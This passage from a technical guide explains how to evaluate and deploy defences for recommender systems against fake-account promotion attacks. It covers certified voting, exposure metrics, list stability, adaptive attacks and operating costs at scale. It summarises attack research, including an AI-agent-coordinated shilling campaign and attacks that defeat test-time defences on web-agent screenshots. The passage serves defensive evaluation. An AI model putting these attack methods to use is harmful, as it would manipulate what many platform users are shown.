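This limit would rarely be useful at PORE's default setting of one vote per copy. The tenth item then has at most 10% of Ana's votes, so with groups of 200 the test can work for at most two fakes. If each copy votes for ten items, nearly every copy can in principle vote for the tenth item, and the test can work for up to 20 fakes. Real votes are more spread out, so the true number would be lower. Nobody seems to have calculated that number on real data.

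Voting doesn't necessarily weaken a promotion attack. If 1% of all accounts are fake, a group of 200 contains two fakes on average, which is also 1%. An attack that succeeds at that ratio against a model trained on all accounts might also succeed in many of the groups. Voting helps most when the attacker has so few accounts that most groups contain none of them.

### Data that may already contain fakes

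PORE calculates its guarantee from clean data, so the guarantee applies to attacks that happen later. A shop that suspects it has already been attacked needs to know whether its current list matches the one it would have without fakes.

Reversing the counting argument answers this if the shop assumes a maximum number of fakes. If 10 of 6,050 accounts are fake, about 28% of the groups of 200 that include Ana are tainted. In the worst case, all of the tainted groups vote for an item because of the attack. So if D leads T by more than 28 percentage points in the current vote, it would also lead in the clean vote. With 60 fakes, D needs a lead of more than 86 points. Jia, Cao and Gong prove a similar result for classifiers when an attacker deletes records, which changes the data in the same way as a shop removing its fakes.

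The result holds only if the assumed maximum is right, which a shop can't confirm from the votes. It could instead calculate PORE's guarantee on records from customers it has verified by other means. That guarantee would apply only to a system trained on those customers' records, with any fakes arriving afterwards.

### Stronger guarantees from the same votes

No certified method for recommenders seems to have followed the one by Lai and colleagues as of December 2026, but work on other kinds of model suggests some improvements.

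PORE assumes that a single fake account controls the vote of any group it joins, because the guarantee has to hold for every algorithm. This is often too pessimistic. In the shop, for example, Zed's original purchases won none of his four groups. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) avoids this pessimism for classifiers whose training labels an attacker can change. It uses knowledge of the models to work out how hard each one's vote is to change, then finds the smallest set of label changes that would overturn the majority. A similar analysis of item-based recommendation might show that many tainted groups still vote for the right items.

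PORE also assesses each user separately, assuming an attack aimed only at that user. The fake ratings that do the most harm to one user's list may do little to another's. In *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) calculate how many predictions a single attack can change at once. An equivalent figure for a recommender would show how many users one attack could affect.

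Chen, Li and colleagues also replace random sampling with hashing, which assigns records to groups by a fixed rule and limits how many groups any record can appear in. Methods for graph networks divide their data in a similar way. *AGNNCert* (2025) describes an earlier method that splits a graph into parts by hashing, classifies each part and counts the votes. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) divides the training graph so that an attack can change only a limited number of the models. Because these methods count every vote instead of estimating the totals from a sample, their guarantees hold with certainty.

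Hashing every customer into exactly one group would leave only one copy able to vote on Ana's list. With item-based recommendation, every copy could vote, because each can learn which films are similar from its own group and then score films for Ana from her ratings, even if she isn't in that group.

With 200 groups of about 30 genuine users, 60 fake accounts could affect at most 60 groups. Each affected group could move one vote from one item to another, so an item with a lead of more than 120 votes would stay ahead. The shop would need 200 training runs instead of 100,000, but it is unclear whether copies trained on only about 30 people each would agree often enough to produce such leads.

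## Testing the layer, including against attackers who know about it

Even PORE's guarantee doesn't limit target exposure, so evidence that a layer stops promotion attacks usually has to come from experiments.

Those experiments need simulated attacks because, as Cheng, Huang and colleagues point out in *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024), production systems rarely supply data with known fake users. The team's open-source library, ShillingREC, provides common attacks and recommendation models. Another library, *RecAD* (2023), also includes defences.

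### The test procedure

1. Write down what the layer is supposed to do and how to measure it. For a promotion attack, that means target exposure and clean accuracy. Fix the number of fake accounts, the list length and the way of choosing targets. Tune the layer on one set of attacks and targets, and keep others for the test.

2. Train the base recommender on the original data, and again on the same data with fake accounts added. If target exposure doesn't rise, find a stronger attack, because the layer has nothing to stop.

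3. Add the layer to both versions. Under attack, every input to the layer must come from the attacked data, including its purchase records, its calibration set and the training data for any model of its own.

4. Replace the layer with a simple reranker that has no defensive part, such as a second ordinary recommender that reorders the same candidates. Run it with and without the attack.

5. Do the same with a defence built into the model, adjusted to cost as much clean accuracy as the layer does.

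6. Repeat all of these runs with new targets, new fake profiles and new random starting values.

7. Measure how far whole lists move, then redesign the attack with full knowledge of the layer.

Each comparison supports a different claim:

| Comparison | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Base recommender, with and without the attack | Whether the attack works |
| Base recommender and layer, both without the attack | What the layer costs or adds in clean accuracy |
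| Base recommender and layer, both under attack | Whether the layer lowers target exposure |
| Layer, with and without the attack | How much of the attack still gets through |
| Layer and simple reranker | Whether the defensive part contributes anything |
| Layer and built-in defence | Whether the shop gives up protection by keeping the defence separate |

Tests need repeated runs because exposure varies a lot between them. Xie and colleagues averaged ten runs for each attack, with different targets and starting values. Without an attack, 4.2% of MovieLens users saw a target in LightGCN's top 20, with a spread of 0.7 percentage points. A layer that appears to lower exposure by half a point in a single run may have done nothing. Using the same targets and starting values on both sides of a comparison removes much of this variation.

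### Why accuracy can't show that the layer stopped an attack

Suppose a shop has 1,000 genuine users and hides ten of each user's real choices for testing. The base recommender shows the target item, T, to 10 users. An attack then puts T in 20th place for another 590. If each item T displaces has a 5% chance of being one of that user's hidden choices, about 30 users lose one hit each, which lowers their recall by 0.1. Average Recall@20 therefore falls only from 0.250 to about 0.247, while T's exposure rises sixtyfold.

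In general, the loss of recall from one target is

(share of users who newly see the target) × (chance that the displaced item was relevant) / (hidden choices per user)

Even if T reached every user, recall would fall by only about 0.005.

Suppose the shop tests two layers. Layer X ranks well but doesn't affect the attack. Layer Y stops most of the attack but removes some good recommendations.

| | Recall@20, no attack | Recall@20, attack | Users who see T, no attack | Users who see T, attack |
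|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base recommender | 0.250 | 0.247 | 10 | 600 |
| With layer X | 0.257 | 0.254 | 12 | 590 |
| With layer Y | 0.246 | 0.246 | 2 | 40 |

Under attack, layer X has better recall than the base recommender had on clean data, which looks like a full recovery. But it also adds 0.007 without an attack, so the gain has nothing to do with defence. Layer Y has the lowest recall in the table and is the only one that protects anybody. (ConsisRec's published test lacks the clean run with the layer, the simple reranker and the exposure counts that would tell these cases apart.)

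A useful summary is the share of the added exposure that a layer stops:

1 − (exposure the attack adds with the layer) / (exposure the attack adds without it)

This is 1 − 578/590 = 2% for layer X and 1 − 38/590 = 94% for layer Y. The survey by Zhang and colleagues gives a similar measure, Robustness Improvement, but its printed formula divides by the difference between the undefended and defended results under attack. That difference is zero when a defence has no effect, so a builder should use the version above.

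Real attacks produce the same pattern. Guan and colleagues tested VENOMREC, the attack on both text and pictures, on Amazon clothing data. With 0.1% of users compromised, the share of users whose hidden item appeared in the top 20 fell only from 34.2% to 33.8%, while the share of users shown the target item rose from zero to 71.7%.

On their toy data, a simple random attack and VENOMREC both lowered accuracy from 34.6% to 32.0%, but VENOMREC's target reached 87% of users, compared with 6% for the random attack's target.

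Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, asked whether shilling attacks called for new evaluation measures. According to *Is Trust Robust?*, they concluded that the usual measures of a recommender's performance don't easily reveal an attack.

### Measuring how far lists move

A tester can compare whole lists to measure the effect of noise, or of attacks that have no specific target and aim to make everyone's recommendations worse. *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations* defines Rank List Sensitivity (RLS) as the average similarity between the lists a recommender produces before and after a change to its training data. Despite the name, a higher score means a more stable recommender.

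One of the paper's two similarity measures is Jaccard similarity, the number of items on both lists divided by the number on at least one. After Zed's attack, Ana's top two changes from D and E to D and T. The two lists share one item out of three, so her score is 1/3. Ben and Cara also score 1/3, while Dan and Eli score 1, so the shop's RLS is 0.6.

Rank-biased overlap (RBO) takes order into account:

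RBO = (1 − p) × sum over depths d of p^(d−1) × (number of items in the top d of both lists) / d

With p at the recommended value of 0.9, agreement near the top counts most. If a builder applies the formula only to the top ten, two identical lists score 0.65 instead of 1, so the builder needs to divide the result by 0.65.

The paper also introduces CASPER, a method for finding the one interaction that, if changed, disturbs a recommender most. Some recommenders train on interactions in the order they happened, so an early change alters everything the model learns afterwards. CASPER links each interaction to the next one by the same user and the next one with the same item, then picks the interaction from which these links lead to the most others. It needs the training data but not the model's parameters.

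The experiments covered four sequential recommenders and four datasets. For each test, the researchers trained a model twice from the same starting values, once with all the data and once with a single interaction changed. One random change altered the ranked lists of all users. These are the RBO scores after one deletion on Foursquare, which has about 193,000 interactions:

| | Random deletion | CASPER's deletion |
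|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.780 | 0.771 |
| TiSASRec | 0.912 | 0.845 |
| JODIE | 0.832 | 0.790 |
| LatentCross | 0.934 | 0.666 |

LatentCross was the most stable of the four models under random deletion but the least stable under CASPER's deletion, so a shop that tested only random changes would have picked the model most vulnerable to CASPER. Replacing an item instead of deleting it lowered LatentCross's score to 0.519 in the worst case, close to the 0.5 that the paper gives for two randomly shuffled lists.

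However, that reference value doesn't fit the formula. With p at 0.9, two shuffled lists of Foursquare's 5,597 places should score about 0.002. A value near 0.5 results from giving every depth equal weight. The published scores therefore probably reflect agreement across the whole catalogue, most of which users never see. The paper's Jaccard scores for the top ten also fell, so the instability reached the visible part of the lists.

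Accuracy again showed almost no sign of the instability, with Recall@10 changing by at most 0.0032 across the four models after a random deletion. The paper gives two reasons for the instability. Small changes in a model's parameters build up over training, and training rewards the model only for ranking the right next item high, which leaves the order of the other items largely to chance.

Averages can also hide changes that cancel out. In an example from Zhang and colleagues' survey, one user's list gains a relevant item and another's loses one, so the hit rate stays the same. When *Decision-Oriented Recommendation Reranking* (2026) shuffled the candidates before ranking them, average NDCG@10 did not change significantly, but individual users' results varied substantially. Ranking the candidates three times in the same order gave stable results, which showed that the shuffling caused the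 variation. Every stability test needs a control like this, such as retraining the base recommender on unchanged data from a different random start.

### Stability without usefulness

A layer that shows everyone the same ten best-sellers from last year has a perfect RLS and keeps T off every list. It would look ideal on stability and target exposure, and only its clean accuracy would show that it is useless.

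Stability also doesn't measure promotion, so an attack that reaches every customer can look far milder than ordinary noise. An attack that puts T in one of the ten places on every list leaves nine of the original items, for a Jaccard score of 9/11, or 0.82. The music recommender described earlier kept only about four of its top ten songs after losing a random 0.1% of its data, for a score of about 0.25 (4/16).

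Bito and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy, consistency, position bias and compute use together for rerankers based on language models. Tests of a defence should also report target exposure.

### What happened when researchers attacked test-time defences properly

The tests so far assume an attacker who doesn't know about the layer. An adaptive attacker designs the attack around the layer, and research on image classifiers shows how much difference this can make. In that research, the attacks make small changes to a picture so that the classifier mislabels it, and a test-time defence cleans the picture or adjusts the model when the classifier runs.

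Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, retested nine such defences with attacks designed for each one. All nine had lower accuracy under attack than their original papers had reported. For one, accuracy fell from 51.0% to 3.7%, and the defence took 518 times as long to run as the model alone. Four did worse than the model they were supposed to protect. The biggest real improvement was from 0% to 33.7%, but the original paper had reported 69.7%.

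One of the original tests had a flaw that is easy to repeat with recommenders. The designers attacked the undefended model and tested the defended one on the resulting pictures. But their software returned the original picture whenever its attack failed, so most of the test pictures were unaltered. In Croce and colleagues' version of that test, the defended model scored 60.9%. When they used an attack that always returned its best attempt, the defended model scored 52.2%, below the undefended model's 53.9%. A recommender test has the same flaw if its fake accounts fail to promote their target even without the defence.

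Later work found the same problem in newer defences. *TARO* (2026) retested CLIPure, which cleans a picture in several steps before classifying it. The earlier test was faulty because it let the attacker see only part of how changing the picture would alter the cleaning. With that corrected, accuracy under attack fell to 0%, from 91.1% for one version and 88.0% for the other. *TARO* adds that this doesn't mean all test-time defences are ineffective.

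*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested simple clean-up methods on images of web-shop pages that AI agents act on. Compressing the images gave 40.0% accuracy against an attacker who didn't know about the defence, and 8.3% against one who did. Adding noise gave 39.6% and 12.1%.

*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) points out that a randomised defence can give different answers for the same input, so a test with too few repeats can misjudge how often an attack succeeds. It also recommends attacking the whole process, not just the classifier at the end.

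A repaired defence also needs to be tested against new attacks. *Keep It Real* (2025) criticises researchers who improved a defence after an attack broke it, then tested the new version only against that attack.

These numbers don't predict how much a recommender layer's performance would drop. An attacker can adjust a picture thousands of times and check the result each time, but fake purchases have no effect until the base recommender has trained on them. ProGRank held up well against passages that attackers had designed to evade it, and PACT held up well against retrained headline writers, but a builder can't assume that an untested layer would do the same.

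### Adaptive tests for a recommender layer

One way to test a layer is to optimise the attack through it. The tester adds the layer to the substitute model the attack already uses and adjusts the fake purchases until the target appears in the final top-K list.

Designing an attack directly against the layer is hard, because most small changes to a fake profile don't move the target across the layer's cutoff, so the tester can't tell whether a change helped. Testers usually replace each cutoff with a smooth approximation while designing the attack, then measure exposure with the real layer. If the layer uses random numbers, the tester should average over several draws.

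The other way is to aim at whatever the layer relies on. This takes less computation and often needs no knowledge of the model.

| What the layer relies on | What the test should include |
|---|---|
| Agreement between similar users' lists | Promotion to a single group with similar tastes |
| Users' flags | Targets that people rarely flag, and people who flag in bad faith |
| Rankings that stay the same when repeated | Targets that keep their place across repeated queries |
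| A rater's past record | Accounts that rate honestly before they attack |
| A majority of models | Enough fake accounts to reach most of the groups |

The audit of the flag filter was a test of this type, since the most damaging group in the audit flagged the videos that the filter rated safest. VENOMREC also works this way, exploiting the agreement between text and pictures that some recommenders rely on. On the clothing data, changing the text and pictures independently gave the target 56.2% exposure, while coordinating the changes so that the text and pictures still agreed gave it 71.7%.

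An attack can also adapt while it is under way. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* describes a coordinating AI agent that directs other agents, which switch roles during the campaign. The attack promoted targets better than earlier methods on several types of recommender and did less harm to ordinary recommendations. A fixed set of fake profiles doesn't test a layer against this kind of attack, so the simulated attacker should get several rounds and be able to observe the results and change its approach after each one.

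An adaptive attack may fail only because the tester carried it out badly. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, warn that many robustness tests use mismatched models, unverified attack code and unequal computing budgets. An attacker who knows about the layer can always ignore that knowledge, so the adaptive attack should do at least as well as the ordinary one. If it doesn't, the tester should report the ordinary attack's result.

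Exposure should also usually rise with the number of fake accounts, as it did when Xie and colleagues increased them from 1% to 9%. The effect of profile size is less predictable. In their tests, adding items to each fake account strengthened the attack up to a point and then weakened it, so a tester should try several sizes.

### How recent attacks fared against existing defences

Two attacks from 2026 show what current defences can and can't do, although neither paper tested an output layer. Xie and colleagues tried their method, Sharpness-Aware Poisoning, against three defences on MovieLens. PCA removes suspected fake users from the training data. APT trains the model with extra fake users of the defender's own, and PamaCF trains it under disturbances adjusted to each user. The figures are the share of genuine users with a target in their top ten, for the strongest undefended attack on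 each base model:

| | No defence | PCA | APT | PamaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGCN | 2.61% | 2.55% | 2.47% | 2.23% |
| Matrix factorisation (BPR) | 1.94% | 1.87% | 1.76% | 1.73% |

Xie and colleagues added their method to three older attacks and ran each on both base models. PamaCF, the best defence in all six cases, lowered the hit ratio by 11% to 19%. In five of the six, the improved attack still did better against PamaCF than the older version did against no defence. These attackers hadn't designed their attacks around the defences, so an adaptive attack could do even better.

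The table doesn't show how much of the remaining exposure comes from the attack. Some users would see the targets even without an attack, and Xie and colleagues don't report how many would do so with each defence in place. PamaCF may therefore stop a larger share of the added exposure than the 11% to 19% suggests.

PamaCF looks much stronger in Zhang and colleagues' survey, which tested it against a bandwagon attack on news data. With matrix factorisation, it reduced the attack's effect on the target's NDCG by 89%, from 0.055 to 0.006. The dataset and measure differ, so the results aren't directly comparable. But a shop that read only the survey's figure would expect far more protection than PamaCF gave against the newer attack.

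Part of the explanation may be that newer fake accounts blend in better. When Xie and colleagues plotted LightGCN's user vectors, the fake accounts from an older attack formed tight clusters, while those from their own attack were scattered among real users. A defence that looks for clusters would have little to detect in the newer attack.

VENOMREC lost even less to the defences that Guan and colleagues tried. These are the results on clothing data:

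| | Users with the target in their top 20 | Users with the target in their top 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 71.7% | 11.6% |
| Filter on users' histories | 71.7% | 11.4% |
| Text normalisation | 71.0% | 14.8% |
| Filter for rare words | 68.2% | 10.0% |

The history filter was unlikely to help much, because it doesn't check the content that the attack changes. Neither text defence checks the pictures. Text normalisation slightly reduced exposure in the top 20 but raised it in the top five, so testing only the top 20 would have missed the harm. An output layer that compares users' lists would probably do badly here too, because a target that appears on 72% of lists looks widely supported.

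### Signs of a weak evaluation

Results from one base model don't show that a layer is model-agnostic. The strongest version of Xie and colleagues' attack on LightGCN raised the share of users who saw a target by 2.5 percentage points on that model but only 0.7 on SGL. The effects of defences also vary between models. In the survey's tests, a training method called APR halved a bandwagon attack's effect on matrix factorisation but slightly increased it on a sequential recommender. A layer that needs only candidate lists will run with any model but may not protect all of them.

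A test that uses only a random attack may not show whether the layer works, because the attack may fail anyway. Xie and colleagues' random attack on LightGCN failed even without a defence, so a layer that changed nothing would have passed the test.

Missing exposure figures are more serious. A paper that reports only recall and NDCG under attack hasn't tested whether the layer stops promotion.

Averages over all users can hide harm to new customers. If 5% of users are new and a layer cuts their recall from 0.20 to 0.10, the overall average falls by only 0.005. New users have short histories, so a layer has little information to distinguish their real interests from noise. Similarly, in the CASPER experiments, users who already had the least accurate recommendations also had the least stable ones. Evaluations should therefore report results separately for users with few, some and many past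 choices.

Unpopular items also need separate results, both as targets and as honest products. With LightGCN on MovieLens, 8.1% of users saw a popular target without an attack, and the strongest attack on popular targets added about 340 users. The strongest attack on unpopular targets added about 25. A layer could prevent those 25 cases by hiding every unpopular item. To catch this, the tester should pick honest items as unpopular as the targets and count how many of the people who would have chosen them still see them.

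## Running the layer at scale

Unlike a test, which can run overnight on a few thousand users, a live layer may have to correct lists for 100 million people, each within a fraction of a second. It may also have to keep working when the base recommender changes.

### How much time a layer has

Large platforms choose items in stages. *OneTrans-V2* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which one model retrieves thousands of candidates from a catalogue of around a billion items, a lightweight model cuts them to hundreds, and a model that uses more compute ranks those. In *GRank* (2025), for example, one step narrows 2,000 candidates to 500. *RelayGR* (2026) puts the limit for the whole process at a few hundred milliseconds for 99% of requests, with tens of milliseconds for the detailed ranking. *TubiFM* (2026) reports that the equivalent time at the streaming service Tubi fell from about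 500 ms to 200 ms when a single model replaced the stages.

Many platforms also rerank a shorter list to choose the few items people see. *PSG* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this step at Kuaishou, which has over 400 million daily users. *GoalRank* (2025) describes it at a short-video platform with over half a billion, and *DeGRe* (2026) at Taobao Flash Shopping, which has over 100 million.

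| | Candidates | Items shown | Time for reranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng et al. | 60 | 6 | 21.0 ms to propose lists, down from 38.4 ms |
| GoalRank | 120 | 6 | 18.6 ms, down from 34.2 ms |
| DeGRe | 12 | 6 | 14.8 ms added, or 6.2 ms with a simpler reranker |

*Denoising Neural Reranker for Recommender Systems* (2025) describes a similar video service, with 50 candidates for six places.

A defence would have to share the time allowed for these rerankers, none of which is itself a defence. Kuaishou allows 50 ms for reranking, with 30 ms to propose lists and 20 ms to choose one. If the first step overruns, the system ends the request. Published times don't transfer well between systems. GoalRank took 18.6 ms in its own paper but 38.4 ms at Kuaishou, where it proposed 50 lists per request instead of producing one directly.

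If the layer runs before the final reranker, it may have 500 candidates to choose from instead of 60, but the reranker can move a demoted item back up. The reranker can't restore an item that the layer has removed, so a filter can run early, while a layer that only demotes items should run last.

### What each kind of layer costs

The table assumes 100 million users with 500 candidates each. The figures are arithmetic estimates, not measurements, except for the flag filter's sorting cost and how voting's training time grows.

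| | Work in advance | Work per request | Extra storage | Refresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between lists | Train vectors on 50 billion links | 500 inner products | 200 GB of lists, plus vectors | When lists change, probably from a daily copy |
| Flag filter | One calibration pass, plus a model of who flags what | 500 risk scores and a sort | One threshold, plus any refills | Regularly, and after each change of base model |
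| Repeated queries | None | 5 to 20 runs of the ranker | Almost none | Only the weight of any penalty |
| Influence limits | Replay the rating history | Up to one step per rater of each candidate | A record for each rater and each user or group | After every rating and verdict |
| Voting | Train thousands of copies | Look up a stored list | About 8 GB of lists and vote counts | Whenever the base recommender retrains |

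ConsisRec needs one link for each candidate on each user's list. MovieLens-1M, with 6,040 users and 40 candidates per user, needs 241,600 links, which a laptop can handle. A system with 100 million users and 500 candidates per user needs 50 billion, about 207,000 times as many. At four bytes per item number, the lists take 200 GB.

Computing with the links is harder than storing them. If each vector has 64 four-byte numbers, one round of updates reads about 26 TB of data, because every link passes a vector in each direction. ConsisRec runs three rounds on the full graph and three on each of three copies with 30% of the links hidden. Each update of the risk scores therefore reads about 240 TB, excluding training. With 60 candidates instead of 500, the total falls to about 29 TB.

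ConsisRec also needs every user's list at once, whereas a live system makes each user's list when they open the app. The layer would therefore have to use stored lists, and an item added to the catalogue after the last update would have no vector.

The flag filter needs very little computation if the platform already has risk scores. De Toni and colleagues point out that the platform can calculate the threshold once and store it, so most of the computation per request is sorting. Sorting N items takes on the order of N × log N steps, which is about two million for the 118,000 videos in their experiment but only about 4,500 for a list of 500. Estimating the risk of 500 items for each request probably takes far more computation than sorting them. Replacement also needs a supply of old items. Users in De Toni and colleagues' analysis watched an average of 7,417 videos each in a month, but the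 platform needn't store them all. Storing a hundred safe videos per user would take 40 GB.

Repeated querying needs no preparation, but it multiplies the work of the ranker, which may already use more compute than any other part of the system. Feng and colleagues' reranker handled 1,320 requests per second on one cloud container with 120 processor threads. At that rate, a platform with 100,000 requests per second would need 76 containers, or 1,516 if the layer ran the reranker 20 times per request.

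Twenty runs in sequence would take 420 ms at 21 ms each. Running them in parallel avoids most of that delay, but the layer has to wait for the slowest one. If 1% of runs are slow, the chance that at least one of 20 is slow is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. With five runs it is 5%. A sensible design would average only the results that arrive in time.

The Influence Limiter's storage grows with the square of the number of users. MovieLens-1M has about 36 million pairs of rater and recipient, but 100 million users would make 10¹⁶ pairs, which would take 40 petabytes at four bytes each. Most pairs will never rate the same item, so the shop needs to store only the reputations that have changed from their starting value. It could also put recipients into 1,000 groups, which cuts the maximum to 100 billion records, or 400 GB, but the damage limit would then cover only predictions that the whole group shares.

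Replaying the history also takes a lot of computation. Each of the million ratings in MovieLens-1M can change a prediction for 6,039 other people, which makes about six billion updates. A shop could save work by calculating predictions only for the items on a user's candidate list, but with 500 candidates and 1,000 raters per candidate, one request still takes 500,000 steps unless the shop stores the intermediate results.

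Voting requires training many models instead of one, but each trains on a smaller group of users. Jia and colleagues found that training time grows in proportion to both the number of models and the size of the groups. Their 100,000 models, each trained on 500 users, process 50 million user histories in total. One ordinary model processes 6,040, so voting takes about 8,300 times as much work. If the ordinary model trains in an hour, training all 100,000 models would take 345 machines a day.

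The extra work always equals the average number of votes each user gets:

votes per user = extra training work = (number of models × group size) / number of users

A platform can't reduce the training work without losing votes. For MovieLens-10M, which has about 72,000 users, Jia and colleagues trained only 1,000 models, on 5,000 users each, because each model took more computation to train. That gives each user about 69 votes. With 100 million users, the same setting would give each user an average of 0.05 votes, so about 95% of them would get no recommendations. To give everyone 1,000 votes, the platform would have to process all its data 1,000 times.

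### Whether leaving the model alone makes a layer scalable

Mo and colleagues call ConsisRec "scalable and non-intrusive" because it works only on the base recommender's output. This is a good reason to call it non-intrusive, but weak evidence that it needs little computation. They report no running times, and ConsisRec trains its own graph model, so the shop has to run two recommenders.

On MovieLens-1M the second model is fairly small, since its graph has 241,600 links, compared with about 700,000 ratings in the training data. Most shops have much less data per customer. The Amazon book data in the GoalRank paper have about 1.96 million interactions from 35,732 users. With 500 candidates per user, the list graph would have 17.9 million links, about nine times as many as the base recommender's graph.

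Methods that change the model are harder to install but can take less computation to run. Oh and colleagues report that FINEST took 6.6 hours on MovieLens-10M and 9.7 hours on Steam, a video-game dataset with 2.6 million users. After that, it adds no computation to a request. At the speed of Feng and colleagues' reranker, 19 extra runs per request would use 9.7 hours of container time after about 2.4 million requests. A service with 100 million daily users would reach that number within an hour. This comparison is rough because the hardware differs and the methods solve different problems. The order-independent ranker in *One Pass, Any Order* is a closer match. It achieves nearly perfect stability in a single run but requires control over the model.

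Among the other methods with measured times, ProGRank takes several seconds per search, and adjusting the model for each user can take more than a second. Both are far beyond the limits above. The term "post-processing" identifies which systems a shop can leave unchanged, but the shop still has to measure the running time for its own number of users and candidates.

### How corrected lists affect the next model

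A post-processing defence can remove item T from Ana's list, but it leaves Zed's purchases in the training data. The base recommender learns from them again each time it is retrained, so T can return as soon as the defence stops running.

People's reactions to the corrected lists also become training data, so acting early can help the defence by preventing fake support from generating real support. Suppose an attack would show T to 600 people, of whom 5% would buy it. Those 30 genuine purchases would continue to support T even after Zed's account was deleted. If the layer cuts that audience to 40, only two people buy T.

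The same process harms honest items that the layer hides by mistake. Suppose the base recommender would show an honest item F to 1,000 people, the layer removes it from 40% of their lists, and each new model shows F in proportion to its most recent clicks. F reaches 600 people in the first period, 360 in the second and only 78 in the fifth. Real models also learn from older data, so the decline would usually be slower. But if F drops off the candidate lists, turning off the layer won't bring it back straight away.

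When the flag filter removes an item, the item collects no new flags, so a risk model that learns only from recent feedback may start to rate it as safe. The filter then lets the item back in, users flag it again, and the cycle repeats.

The layer also looks better in tests when the test data comes from users who were shown its corrected lists. People rarely choose items they don't see, so an item the layer always removes will hardly ever appear among the held-out choices used to measure recall. Removing it then appears not to reduce recall.

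A shop can show the uncorrected list for a random 1% of requests and record both lists every time. The uncorrected lists give a fairer measure of what the layer removes, but they leave a few people exposed to an attack. A small shop may need more than 1% to learn anything. The shop should also mark items that the layer removed as "not shown" in the training data, so that the next model doesn't treat them as items people saw and ignored.

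### When the base recommender changes

A new model can make an old threshold wrong even if it ranks every item in the same order. In the earlier example, a threshold of 0.95 removed only T from Ana's list. If a new model lowers her estimated chances of not flagging D, T and E to 0.96, 0.80 and 0.94, the same threshold removes E as well.

Tubi retrains the model in *TubiFM* every day on recent behaviour. De Toni and colleagues recommend updating the threshold periodically, but a weekly update would leave it out of date most of the time if the model changes daily. One solution is to keep the risk model separate and update it less often than the base recommender. Its scores for a given user and item then stay the same between updates, although the candidates still change. Another is to remove a fixed share of each list instead of applying a fixed score threshold. This still works when the scale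 of the scores changes, but it removes items even from lists with nothing wrong with them.

New calibration data should come from the new model's lists, because users can't have flagged videos that the old model never showed. For a limit of 0.15%, the calibration rule needs at least 666 users, and with only that many it allows almost no flags. With 10,000 users, their risks can total at most 14, which allows 280 flags on lists of 20. A service with a million daily users could collect that much data in a day from 1% of them.

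When the shop changes its base model, ConsisRec has to rebuild its graph from the new lists, and PORE has to retrain every copy. For a layer that queries a language model repeatedly, the shop can rerun the stability test from Zhang and colleagues on the new ranker. The Influence Limiter is the least affected, because its damage limit holds whatever predictions the base recommender makes. But raters keep the reputations they earned by moving the old model's predictions, and those reputations may not reflect how useful their ratings are to the new one.

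### From trial run to switching off

1. Run the layer on copies of live requests without showing anyone the results. Feng and colleagues measured speed this way to avoid affecting users. Test at the busiest time of day and with the longest candidate list. One version of their reranker took 14 ms with 20 candidates and 107 ms with 60, and ran out of memory with 100. Record the time that 99% of requests stay within, not just the average.

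2. Set a time limit for the layer and decide what people see when it overruns. The base recommender's list is the simplest choice, but it lets an attack through whenever the layer is overloaded, and an attacker may be able to cause that by sending many requests. If the shop stores each user's last corrected list, it can show that instead.

3. Try the layer on a random group of users. The trial in *DeGRe* used 2% of traffic for eight days, Feng and colleagues used two groups of 10% for seven days, and *GoalRank* used groups of about an eighth of users for at least 14 days. There may be no attack during the trial, so its main purpose is to measure what the layer costs in normal use. Even small losses matter, since Kuaishou typically adopts a new model if it raises the time people spend on the app by 0.1%. A short trial will miss most of the feedback effects, because both groups' clicks train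 the same base recommender.

4. Extend the layer to everyone except for the 1% of requests with uncorrected lists, and check these figures every day:

| Figure | What a sudden change may mean |
|---|---|
| Requests that reach the time limit | Overload or longer candidate lists |
| Items changed per list | An attack, a new base model or a fault in the layer |
| Each item's exposure before and after the layer | Promotion that the layer misses, or an honest item that it hides |
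| Choices from corrected and uncorrected lists | A loss of good recommendations |
| Flags and repeated items | Bad-faith flagging or a filter that is too strict |

The shop should use past variation to set its alarms. If people flag 0.15% of recommendations, a sample of 100,000 will contain about 150 flags, with a standard deviation of about 12 if the flags are independent. An alarm at 187, three standard deviations above the average, would rarely go off by chance. People who flag heavily make the real variation larger, so the shop should check the alarm level against several ordinary weeks.

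5. Recalibrate after every change of base model, and whenever the figures drift without any sign of an attack. If there may have been an attack, first set aside feedback from the suspicious accounts, or the new threshold will treat the attack as normal behaviour. Keep the old threshold in case the new one works badly.

6. Decide in advance what would justify switching the layer off, such as two weeks in which people choose noticeably less from corrected lists and there is no sign of an attack. Before switching it off, delete any known fake records and retrain the base recommender. Then turn the layer off for a few users and watch the items it had been demoting. If their exposure jumps, turn it back on and investigate those items, since the fake records may still be affecting the model.
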